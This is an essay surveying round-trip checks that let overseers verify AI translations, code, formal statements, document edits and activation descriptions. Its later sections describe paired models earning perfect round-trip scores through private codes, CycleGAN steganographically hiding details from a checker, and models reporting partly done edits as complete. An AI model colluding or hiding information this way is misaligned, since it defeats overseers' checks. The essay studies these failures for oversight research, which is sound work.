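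Deng and colleagues cite evidence that extra information can increase people's trust in a system just by being there, even when it points to an error. That may partly explain what happened to the writers. But back-translation didn't reassure the physicians, who rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at only 1.6 out of 5. They had just read 28 sentences full of problems, whereas most of the writers' translations were fine. So people seem to respond to what a back-translation contains, at least when the errors are gross.

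### Asking questions about the translation

A reader comparing two long English sentences can easily miss one changed word. The question table tries to make this harder. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe how they produce it:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the source sentence. A second model checks the list, and the program drops any fact that the sentence doesn't support.
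2. A language model writes questions about those facts, typically three or four for a sentence.
3. The model answers the questions from the source sentence.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from the returned text.
5. The program compares the two sets of answers. It can show them to a reader or combine them into a score.

Take the sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold." Suppose a translator has written "severe" instead of "mild".

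| Question | Answer from the source text | Answer from the returned text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold |

The reader can go straight to the first row. One participant in the Spanish study said the colours helped with this kind of difference, between "mild" and "severe".

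The table still depends on the back-translation. If Google Translate has changed "severe" back to "mild", both answers will be "very mild symptoms", so the answers will match just as the sentences do. The questions also come from the source, so if the translation adds a warning that isn't in the source, there may be no question about it.

AskQE also has trouble with changes of strength, such as "small" becoming "very small". Such a change may not matter much in a set of instructions, but in a survey's answer options it could change the results.

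### How many errors are still visible after the return step?

Ki and colleagues, the AskQE team, expected a good translation system to hide few errors when it translated a text back into the source language. At worst, they expected it to add some errors and make the reader too cautious. Survey researchers would find this optimistic, but the team did test it.

The researchers took English sentences about COVID-19 with human translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, and had GPT-4o insert errors into the translations. Google Translate then translated these back into English, and GPT-4 judged whether each error was still identifiable. On average, it found 88% of harmful additions, 87% of omissions and 90% of altered meanings. The rate was lowest for omissions in Tagalog (83%) and highest for altered meanings in Hindi (94%).

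GPT-4 had an advantage over an overseer because the researchers gave it the correct translation as well as the faulty one, which showed it what errors to look for. Real readers will therefore find fewer errors than GPT-4 did.

Oksanen got a similar result for farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, using a much smaller model for the back-translation. Before the model was trained on manuals, its back-translations still showed 87% of the planted errors, excluding one type that the automatic scoring couldn't judge reliably. They showed all of the changed units and 97% of the changed numbers, but only 70% of the words replaced with their opposites, such as "on" for "off". After the training, the total fell to 67%, and the share of weakened "musts" that were still visible fell from 94% to 30%.

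With an untrained return model, the return step hid about one in eight planted errors. If the check misses 12% of wrong translations and the reader notices every visible error, a match reduces the chance of an error from 20% to about 4%, with the other assumptions unchanged from the earlier calculation.

The readers in the Spanish study accepted 38% of the bad translations and rejected about a fifth of the good ones. At those rates, an accepted translation has about an 11% chance of containing an error. If back-translation also hid 12% of the errors in the study's ten bad sentences, the readers accepted roughly three in ten of the errors they could have seen. This is a rough estimate from ten sentences, but it suggests that better presentation could help as much as better back-translation.

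Both user studies also contained far more bad translations than people normally see. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions, and 2% of its Spanish ones, could have caused clinically significant harm. If 8% of translations were bad, readers who judged them as the Spanish study's readers did would reduce the risk to about 4%. But about four out of five translations they rejected would be good, and a hospital that followed their advice would need many interpreters.

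### Why do these results look better than the survey results?

Back-translation hid most of the known faults in Behr and Braun's experiment with German survey questions, but only about one in eight in AskQE. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of error. To plant an altered meaning, GPT-4o was instructed to add or remove a negation or replace a word with its opposite. In the example it received, medicine failed to relieve someone's *pleasure* instead of their pain. An English reader will notice that error, but can't tell from the word "depressed" that there is a problem with *depressiv*.

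Natural errors are often less clear-cut than planted ones. Ki and colleagues also ran AskQE on machine-translated biomedical texts in which professional translators had marked the errors. They scored each translation by how many words the answers drawn from it shared with the answers drawn from the source, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Errors | Mildest group | Most serious group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
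| Planted | 0.815 (misspellings) | 0.496 (altered meanings) | 0.319 |
| Natural | 0.736 (neutral) | 0.688 (critical) | 0.048 |

The score still falls as the natural errors get worse, but so little that it would be hard to identify a bad translation from its score alone. Good translations also lose points when a correct answer comes back in different words. Even in the group with the mildest natural errors, fewer than half of the answers matched exactly.

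The scores still have some use. In a simulation, Ki and colleagues used them to accept or reject each biomedical translation, and the decisions matched the professional translators' ratings 76% of the time. Decisions based on a score that compared the source directly with the back-translation matched 69% of the time. Natural errors also aren't always subtle, as the physicians found. But better translation systems are most likely to eliminate the most obvious errors, so the remaining ones may increasingly resemble those in survey translations.

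The tasks also differed. AskQE's figure covers only whether an error was visible in the back-translation, whereas the German count also includes faults that reviewers overlooked or a translator failed to correct. The readers in the Spanish study had an easier job than those reviewers, because to get a decision right they only had to suspect a problem and ask for a bilingual review, not identify the problem.

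They were also working to a lower standard. Five of the ten translations that counted as safe to share contained small planted faults, such as a misspelling or an unusual word order. Bilingual annotators reasonably thought that a neighbour could cope with these faults, but a survey team would have corrected them.

By the standard that survey teams use, those five are also faults, which makes 15 of the 20 translations faulty. If readers with a back-translation accepted those five as often as they accepted the other safe translations, they missed about 52% of the faults.

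## Do round trips work for code, formal mathematics and edited documents?

A manager who doesn't know SQL, the usual language for database queries, asks an AI system for all invoices that are at least 30 days overdue. The system writes a query that selects invoices *more than* 30 days overdue. A second model, which has not seen the request, describes the query as "invoices 30 days overdue". The manager sees the "30 days" they asked for and accepts the query.

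This is a false match. The return step lost the words "more than", and the manager read the rest the way they had meant it. But a query is easier to try out than a questionnaire, because nobody has to recruit respondents. The manager can run it on three made-up invoices:

| Days overdue | Should the query list it? | Does it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | No | No |
| 30 | Yes | No |
| 31 | Yes | Yes |

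The manager can spot the error from the invoice that is exactly 30 days overdue. They can do this without knowing SQL, as long as they have a clear idea of what they asked for.

*GBV-SQL* (2025) presents a system that checks queries in this way. A language model explains each query in detail in English, compares the explanation with the user's question, and corrects the query if the two differ. When the system chooses between the original and the corrected query, it also looks at what each one returns.

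The description covers every possible invoice but can be vague or wrong, while the test is exact but covers only the invoices in it. If the manager had tried the query on 20 random invoices, each equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 90 days overdue, there would have been an 80% chance that none was exactly 30 days overdue, in which case the query would have passed. Somebody therefore has to think of the borderline case and include it in the test.

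Software can search for such cases if a correct query is available for comparison. *SpotIt* (2025) used this approach to find wrong queries that ordinary tests had missed, but some of the disagreements came from mistakes in the human-written reference queries. The manager should fill in the "should" column personally, because a model that got "at least" wrong in the query may well get it wrong again in the test.

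### Describing a program and writing it again

The best-known round-trip method for code starts with the program instead of the request. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model describe a piece of working code in at most 128 characters. They removed the code and had the same model write it again from the description. The round trip counted as successful if the new code passed the original's tests.

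The aim was to compare models without paying people to write programming problems. The independent standard was the models' ordinary benchmark scores, which measure how often a model solves a problem described by a person. Across seven models, round-trip scores correlated with benchmark scores at 0.96, both for general programming and for data science. A buyer can therefore use round trips to find out which model is better at code. The results don't include a rate of false matches, because nobody checked whether each description was right.

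Some of the successes did not depend on the description. Allamanis and colleagues measured this by replacing the description with the words "TODO: Implement." and asking for the code again. The table below shows their results for general programming problems, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Success with a description | Success without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% |
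| Gemini v1 Pro | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Gemini Nano 2 did four-fifths as well without any description as with one, presumably because a function's name often indicates what it should do. All these models are old, but stronger models are probably better at guessing too.

The same thing can happen when an overseer starts from a request. Programmers and models put English comments and names in their code. Suppose the model that wrote the faulty query added the comment "invoices at least 30 days overdue". A second model might repeat that comment, giving the overseer back their own words, much as an untranslated English term always survives back-translation. It seems sensible to remove comments and replace descriptive names before the return step.

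Later work has mostly confirmed that models are inconsistent on round trips through code. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) asked models to work out what a program does to an input and then recover the input from the result. The models lost information or invented details, even with better prompts and extra training. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) points out that even a successful round trip can preserve a wrong claim if both steps share an error.

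Another approach skips the description and compares several programs written for the same request. If two of them give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that such disagreement identified about two-thirds of incorrect programs on the average task, with no false alarms. The method misses errors that all the programs share, as when a model misreads "at least" every time.

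A separately written program can help with that. In an experiment in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026), a model generated ten programs from one specification for deciding who may access what. The researchers compared each program's responses with a reference program's, which they had written independently. But an overseer who can't program would have to get the reference from someone else, and a mistake in the specification could still affect all eleven programs.

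### What a proof checker doesn't check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 including both ends.) Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

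| What the Lean statement means | Is it the theorem? |
| --- | --- |
| A continuous function on a *nonempty* compact set has a highest value. | Yes |
| A continuous function on a compact set has a highest value. | No. It is false for the empty set, which has no values at all. |
| For every point in a nonempty compact set, some point has a value at least as high. | No. It is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself. |

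A round trip could easily favour the wrong version. The second statement comes back as almost exactly the original sentence, because both leave out "nonempty". The correct version comes back with an extra condition, which an overseer who doesn't know the subject might question. Lean would eventually expose the second version, since nobody can prove a false statement, but it would accept a one-line proof of the third.

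Computer programs can have the same problem. In the programming language Dafny, a *contract* states what a piece of code must guarantee, and a verifier proves that the code does so. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this contract, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

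Such errors have been common in machine-written mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 as well formed, but two language models that compared them directly with the English accepted only 131. Human reviewers checked the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the statements Lean accepted did not match the textbook's meaning.

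Newer models do much better. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two judges accepted 83% of the statements from each. Most of the 54 rejections were false alarms, since a closer review classed only 4 as translation errors.

Lean's strictness can also introduce unfaithful statements. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proof steps into Lean and explains the result in ordinary language. Experts judged its treatment unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One main reason was that Lean rejected students' mistakes as written, so the system kept revising the step until it worked. The same kind of helpful repair spoils back-translations, but here it happens in the forward step.

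### How often do unfaithful formal statements pass?

Amster and colleagues ran the most direct test of the round trip. They collected 3,234 pairs, each containing an English requirement and a formal statement. In about half the pairs, the statement was faithful to the requirement. Most of the unfaithful statements had been deliberately altered, for example by negating a theorem, changing a number or turning "at least" into "more than". They also rewrote many of the faithful statements without changing their meaning, so that a model could not score well just by detecting edits.

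Claude Haiku 4.5 described each formal statement in English without seeing the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared that description with the English requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array (a list of items), but the contract removed the last element instead. Haiku described this accurately, and Sonnet spotted the difference.

For comparison, Sonnet also read the requirement and the formal statement side by side, with no description in between. It had the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors in both cases. The table below shows the results for Lean and Dafny. Its last column applies the formula used earlier for the German survey questions, assuming 20% of statements are wrong to begin with.

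| Method | Wrong statements that passed | Right statements rejected | Chance of an error after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lean, round trip | 11.6% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| Lean, direct reading | 4.1% | 29.5% | 1.4% |
| Dafny, round trip | 5.5% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Dafny, direct reading | 7.7% | 14.4% | 2.2% |

Amster and colleagues favour the round trip because it does better when the two kinds of mistake are averaged, in these languages and in two others. Most of its advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. Someone who mainly fears false matches would choose direct reading for Lean, where the round trip let through nearly three times as many wrong statements.

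The experiments also support the old rule that a back-translator should not see the original. When Haiku saw the requirement before describing the formal statement, the share of errors that the pair of models caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Showing the formal statement to the second model also made the results worse, mainly because that model then rejected faithful statements more often.

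Miss rates would probably be higher than these in real work. Negated theorems made up 44% of the wrong Lean statements, and a negation is about the easiest error to notice. If the round trip caught every one of them, it must have missed about 21% of the rest. The statements were also short. The round trip's advantage over direct reading largely disappeared with the strongest judge model tested, in a version of the check where the judge also saw the formal statement.

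The results for errors that models make by themselves are less encouraging. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined three large projects in which AI agents had translated mathematical texts into Lean. A model that read the Lean directly judged that 18% to 42% of the statements differed from their sources. In one case, a theorem about matrices of any size had become seven theorems, one for each size from 1 to 7.

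A round trip, in which a different model compared the two English texts, flagged about as many statements as the direct judge, but often different ones. In the project on numerical analysis, the direct judge flagged 40 of 95 statements and the round trip flagged 38. They disagreed about 26, so the round trip must have passed 14 of the 40 that the direct judge flagged.

Some of those 14 may not have been real errors. Two of the researchers checked ten of the direct judge's flags and agreed with eight. If the same share holds for all 40 flags, about 32 were real errors, and the round trip missed between 6 and 14 of them (19% to 44%). This is a rough estimate, and nobody checked the round trip's own verdicts. Still, it suggests that the round trip missed a larger share of these errors than of planted ones, just as natural translation errors were harder to detect than planted ones.

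Amster and colleagues cite two older results that support the same conclusion. In a round-trip check, Clover, the source of their Dafny examples, accepted all 60 correct programs but also 30% to 60% of each kind of incorrect program. In a test called Mathesis, which used model-written Lean statements labelled by people, direct reading scored 0.85 and the round trip 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both kinds of mistake. Both results came from models that are now well out of date.

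A more careful comparison might help. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) has a model check, clause by clause and in both directions, whether everything in one text also appears in the other. This should make a missing condition harder to overlook, but it can't help if the description has left the condition vague.

An overseer can also test something like the behaviour of a formal statement. For the sorting contract, the overseer can look for a plainly wrong program that satisfies it. AlphaVerus, another system that Amster and colleagues describe, automates this search, because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to write weaker contracts. In the Verus-SpecGym benchmark, a model reading specifications missed a quarter of the faults that an executable test caught. For a theorem, a mathematician can try small or extreme cases, such as the empty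 set.

### Letting a solver compare the results

People and language models can both misjudge whether two English sentences mean the same thing. To avoid this, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) added a third translation in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A model translates a rule from a Texas traffic or wildlife law into a logical formula, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into a second formula. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

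The solver is reliable, but it compares the two formulas only with each other, not with the original rule. Suppose a law bans stopping on a bridge except in an emergency, and the first formula leaves out the exception. The English description and the second formula will leave it out too, and the solver will correctly report that the two formulas agree. If the translations into English and back into a formula are perfect, *any* first formula will pass, however wrong it is. Someone who reads the English description next to the law is more likely than the solver to catch this error.

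The method works somewhat better than this argument suggests, probably because a confusing rule tends to cause trouble in every step. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas against the original rules without knowing the solver's verdict:

| Solver's verdict | Formula faithful | One detail wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two formulas agree | 13 | 1 |
| The two formulas differ | 8 | 3 |

Agreement was a good sign in this small sample, but most of the formulas that failed the check were fine. However, an automatic comparison of the original rules with the returned English found signs of changed meaning in about 16% of the rules that had passed. Amrollahi and colleagues say that even formulas that pass need expert review before anyone uses them where safety is at stake.

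*ITPEval* (2026) uses the same three translations for mathematics, but its final test is weaker. It checks whether the resulting statements are well formed but doesn't compare their meanings, so all three versions of the theorem about compact sets would pass. About 11% of the Lean statements were well formed.

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Overseers who can read a document may still not have time to check every change an AI system makes to it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied this problem by having models make an edit and then undo it, with each step in a fresh session. The final document should be the same as the original. In one task, the forward step splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the return step merges them back into one file in date order.

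The researchers tried this with 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, crystallography and sheet music, and chained ten round trips. The score is the percentage of the original document that survived.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

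The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content. Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips, each losing at least ten points, while many others did almost no damage. Someone who spot-checked two or three edits could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong. Python code was the only kind of document that most models handled without loss. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, given how much GPT 5.4 improved on GPT 4o in 16 months.

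The damage was difficult to measure. A recipe that calls for 800 g of butter instead of 200 g looks almost unchanged, while one with its ingredients in a different order may look quite different and work just as well. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each field to pick out what matters, such as quantities and cooking steps in recipes. When they had GPT 5.4 compare the documents instead, its scores correlated at only 0.47 with the programs' scores on the harder cases, where the two documents were of similar length. Models asked to judge similarity tended to overlook small changes with serious consequences.

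A model can score well without making the edit correctly, because the score measures only whether the content survived. A model that returned the accounts unchanged both times would get a perfect score. Few models went that far, but GPT 5.4, which judged whether the models had attempted the whole task, classed 9.5% of the steps in near-perfect round trips as only partly carried out. This is the closest the study comes to a rate of false matches, and it leaves out edits that a model attempted in full but got wrong.

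Laban and colleagues assume that undoing an edit will rarely cancel out an error made in the first step. This assumption is reasonable for a random slip, such as a lost line, but less so for a consistent mistake. One of their tasks is to convert the accounts into euros. If a model uses the same wrong exchange rate in both directions, the original amounts all come back correct even though every euro amount was wrong.

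A bad score, like a bad back-translation, doesn't show which step caused the error. Many edits also can't be reversed. Nobody can recover a report from its summary, and there is no single way to undo "make this more persuasive". The researchers got around some of these limits by having the model keep a record, for example of the original order of the sections, but this changes the task.

When the document is a program, an overseer can compare how the versions behave. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025), which also puts models through chains of reversible changes, compares versions of Python code by running them on test inputs. With a set of accounts, an overseer can check whether the split lost anything by adding up the separate files and comparing the sum with the original total, without undoing the edit. That would reveal a missing payment, but not one filed under the wrong type of expense.

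## What happens when a model is rewarded for passing the round trip?

In most of the experiments so far, nobody had trained the models to pass a round trip. Developers have a reason to try, because the check produces a score without anyone having to read the target text. But two models that train together can earn a perfect score by using a private code.

In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth (2020) compares AI alignment to getting English translated by Korean speakers who don't know we want a translation. We could pay them whenever they happen to translate something correctly, but then somebody has to check the Korean. One trick he considers is having a second group translate the Korean back and paying both groups when the result matches the original.

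A commenter imagined the same arrangement with AI systems. A person gives one AI instructions to carry out in a game world, and a second AI watches and reports what happened. Both are rewarded if the report is close enough to the instructions. The commenter expected the first AI to end up writing the instructions somewhere in the game for the second to copy into its report. The two would then get a perfect score without the instructions being carried out.

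### Every reshuffling gets the same score

Copying the source text is only one way to pass without translating it. Let *f* be the forward step and *b* the return step. Let *p* be any rule that replaces each target sentence with a target sentence, using each one exactly once as a replacement. Because *p* never gives two sentences the same replacement, a reverse rule, *p*⁻¹, recovers the originals.

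Now add *p* to the end of the forward step and *p*⁻¹ to the beginning of the return step. For any source sentence *x*, the new round trip gives:

***b*(*p*⁻¹(*p*(*f*(*x*)))) = *b*(*f*(*x*))**

The reshuffling and its reverse cancel out, so the returned text is exactly what it was before. Any score that compares it with the source text therefore stays the same, whether that score was perfect or poor.

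Take a language of three Korean commands: *meomchwo* ("stop"), *ga* ("go") and *gidaryeo* ("wait").

| Source text | Correct Korean | Reshuffled Korean | What a Korean speaker does | Returned text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | *meomchwo* | *ga* | Goes | Stop |
| Go | *ga* | *gidaryeo* | Waits | Go |
| Wait | *gidaryeo* | *meomchwo* | Stops | Wait |

There are six ways to pair three Korean words with three English ones, and all six score perfectly if the return step uses the same pairing. Only one of the six is correct. Three others get one word right and swap the other two, and the remaining two get every word wrong. With ten words there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, of which only one is correct.

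A perfect score shows that the Korean text contains enough information to recover the original, but not that a Korean speaker would understand the Korean.

The proof doesn't show that training will lead to a wrong code, because the right one scores just as well. A model already proficient in Korean will probably start close to the right code, and the reward won't push it away unless another code scores better.

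### When a wrong code scores better

This can happen when a correct target text cannot contain everything in the source. An early example is CycleGAN, a 2017 image model that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. Its training rewarded maps that looked real and photographs that matched the originals after the round trip.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies a model trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The reconstructed photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. One original photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed a plain grey area there, yet the dots reappeared in the right places. The model had hidden the details in variations in the map too faint to see. When the researchers added a little noise to the map or saved it as a compressed JPEG, the model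 could no longer reconstruct the photograph properly.

An ordinary map leaves out rooftop colours and most trees, so nobody could rebuild the original photograph exactly from it. A model that hides those details in the map therefore scores higher on the round trip than one that draws an ordinary map.

Something similar could happen in translation. Finnish uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". Two models rewarded for returning the right English pronoun might settle on a slightly odd Finnish word order whenever the person is a woman. This would raise the score a little while making the Finnish slightly worse.

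### What can rule out the wrong codes?

One remedy is to keep the return translator unchanged during training and reward only the forward model. If the return translator always reads *ga* as "go", a forward model that writes *ga* for "stop" will get "go" back and lose its reward. The proof no longer applies, because it depends on both steps changing together.

The reward still can't distinguish between target sentences that the return translator renders in the same way. For example, the German words *depressiv* and *deprimiert* can both come back as "depressed". Training on this reward may also make such accidental false matches systematic. A forward model that tries millions of sentences will find flawed wordings that the return translator corrects, and these receive the same reward as good translations.

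Chu and colleagues deliberately searched for such an input. They held CycleGAN's return step fixed, started from a map and looked for a small change that would make the return step produce a photograph of their choice. They found one for almost any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. Training the two steps together had made CycleGAN's return step easier to fool, so one trained separately should be harder to fool, though a thorough search might still succeed.

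A developer can also require the target text to be something a Korean speaker might plausibly write. Suppose both languages use "stop" for half of all commands, "go" for 30% and "wait" for 20%. In the reshuffled code, *ga* ("go") would turn up half the time instead of 30%. But if "go" and "wait" each made up 25%, a model could swap them without changing any frequencies.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove the general version. A pair of translators with a perfect round trip and perfectly plausible outputs keeps both after any reshuffling that leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and any two perfect pairs differ by exactly one such reshuffling. They also had CycleGAN translate a set of images into the same set, where the obvious solution is to change nothing, and found that it could learn a reshuffling instead.

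Real text has far more structure than three commands, so fewer reshufflings go unnoticed. For example, a story in which a driver goes at every red light would seem strange. But checking whether output is plausible does little to prevent hidden details. CycleGAN's training included a test of whether the maps looked real, and CycleGAN still hid details in them.

The most direct remedy, which Wentworth also suggests, is to give the Korean to someone outside the training and see what they do. A driver who reads *ga* will drive on, however the return model would translate it. Brislin did much the same when he handed out coloured paper in Guam. A program can be tested by running it, as with the overdue invoices. However, the test covers only what people try, and some instructions are too dangerous to try.

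### Translation without a dictionary

How far can plausibility go by itself? Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, study this question with sperm whales in mind. Researchers can record whales, but they have no whale dictionary and no bilinguals. Goldwasser and colleagues define the correct translation as what a mermaid fluent in both languages would write. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

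- The translator is one-to-one, so it never gives two source texts the same translation. (A perfect round trip guarantees this too.)
- The correct translator is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The learner has a *prior*, a measure of how plausible each English text would be as a translation. A language model might supply one. GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times likelier than the same sentence with "father".

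The learner then picks the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with Welsh:

| Welsh sentences | English sentences |
| --- | --- |
| *bwytaodd siarc siarc* | sharks eat sharks |
| *bwytaodd siarc eog* | sharks eat salmon |
| *bwytaodd eog bennog* | salmon eat herring |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

Someone who knows no Welsh can work out most of this even if the sentences come in random order. *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it should be the shark. *Eog* is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, which makes it the salmon, and *bennog* must be the herring. A code that swapped the shark and the salmon would have salmon eating sharks, which happens in none of the English sentences.

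The first theorem covers languages of this kind, where sentences state facts about pairs of things. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the learner gets wrong is at most a constant times:

**log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)**

Here *n* is the number of things the target language describes, *r* is how many of them the source language mentions, and *d* is the average number of facts about each. The agreement between the two languages' facts is *α*, from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of source sentences available. More source sentences shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks only if there are more facts about each thing or the facts agree better. If the agreement halves, the learner needs four times as many facts per thing to keep the first term the same.

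The second theorem drops the structure inside sentences. The only clue is that a share *α* of all texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible source text into nonsense, and the learner can then discard it. If there are *K* candidate translators and *T* source texts, the error is at most a constant times:

**ln *K* / (*α* × the smaller of *m* and *T*)**

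If the learner treats every reshuffling of *T* sentences as a candidate, *K* is at least *T*!, the number of possible orderings. The logarithm of *T*! grows faster than *T*, so for a large language the theorem guarantees nothing. The learner has to start with a far shorter list of candidates, for instance by allowing only translators that treat each word consistently.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a correct translation is possible without any parallel texts, provided that the language is rich enough and the two sides have something in common. They tested the theorems on artificial languages and don't claim that either model describes real ones. Finding the most plausible candidate can also take an impractical amount of computation.

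The practical systems of the time needed the two languages and their texts to have a lot in common. They began by matching words according to which other words each resembled, then improved by translating text back and forth. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) found that quality fell quickly when the two collections of text came from different fields, such as United Nations documents in Russian and ordinary web pages in English. It also fell when the languages were dissimilar. Newer systems are better, but an overseer whose AI system writes about matters no human has written about may still have little idea of what a plausible translation would be.

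### Nobody speaks Klingon

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this difficulty with Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. A developer trains a language model on large amounts of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them, and no person speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each language and presumably knows enough to translate, but it is unclear how anybody could reward it for trying its best. Its best effort would include explanations such as "a small animal, perhaps like a frog, but I'm not sure".

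To train such a model, people usually compare two of its answers and choose the better one. Here they would be comparing two English versions of a sentence they can't read.

Debate doesn't readily solve the problem either. Suppose one model claims that *qapla* means "great success" and another that it means "minor success". Each could cite passages that use the word, but each passage is only weak evidence, so the judge would have to combine a great many of them. The debaters would also have to agree on what the other words in each passage mean, which may be just as hard. And the models may be unable to produce the evidence at all, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which they learned what a word means.

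Christiano's tentative proposal goes roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person.
2. The person uses those explanations to predict the next word in real Klingon texts.
3. The helper earns a reward when the predictions are good.
4. The person then uses the helper to judge translations, and these judgements train the translator.

The advantage over Wentworth's two groups is that real Klingon texts already exist, and the models cannot change them by cooperating. But Christiano called the idea a "vague hope", because a helper can earn its reward without explaining anything.

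One commenter imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person which Klingon word comes next, or it could invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person would predict correctly either way. Christiano similarly worried that, unless the developer has a good way of favouring believable explanations from the start, the helper could turn into another copy of the model that knows Klingon.

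Another commenter was more hopeful, since wrong meanings should lead people to wrong predictions. That is true of large mistakes, but if the helper consistently confuses two kinds of frog, a person's predictions may be just as good as before, and nobody notices this reshuffling either. In the discussion, Christiano thought a crude rule, that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean, might be enough for translation. He worried more about harder cases, such as when a model's intuitions about a business plan come from evidence that no person has seen.

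### Putting a model's internal states into words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use a rewarded round trip to translate numbers that nobody can read. A language model holds a long list of these numbers, called an *activation*, at each point as it processes a text. The researchers train one model, the *verbalizer*, to describe an activation in English. A second model, the *reconstructor*, turns the description back into numbers. The closer these are to the original numbers, the larger the verbalizer's reward.

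This reverses the overseer's usual situation. The overseer can read the target text, an English description, but can't tell whether it is true because the source is unreadable.

For three Claude models, the round trip recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, or how much they differ from their average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text as their scores rose. The researchers now start by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

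They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information must have been mainly in the ordinary meaning of the words. The test resembles saving CycleGAN's map as a JPEG, except that here most of the information survived.

The verbalizer sometimes copies sentences from the text the model was reading, as the commenter on Wentworth's post might have predicted. It can't copy everything because its descriptions are too short.

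The method has helped find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers searched the training data. They found questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

In another test, the researchers took a description that mentioned a planned rhyme on "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with the new rhyme. This result is evidence from outside the round trip, because the model writing the poem had no part in the reward.

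### How true are the descriptions?

Many of the individual claims are false. In the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, a checking model found support for 64% of the claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about people or things in it, and 24% of those about details. Anyone can check these claims against the text the model was reading, but there is no such source for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

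In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested whether the round trip needs true descriptions. They trained two verbalizer–reconstructor pairs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One pair started from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. A model then judged how many of the claims were plausible given the text.

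| Starting summaries | Variance recovered after training | Plausible claims before the reward | Plausible claims after |
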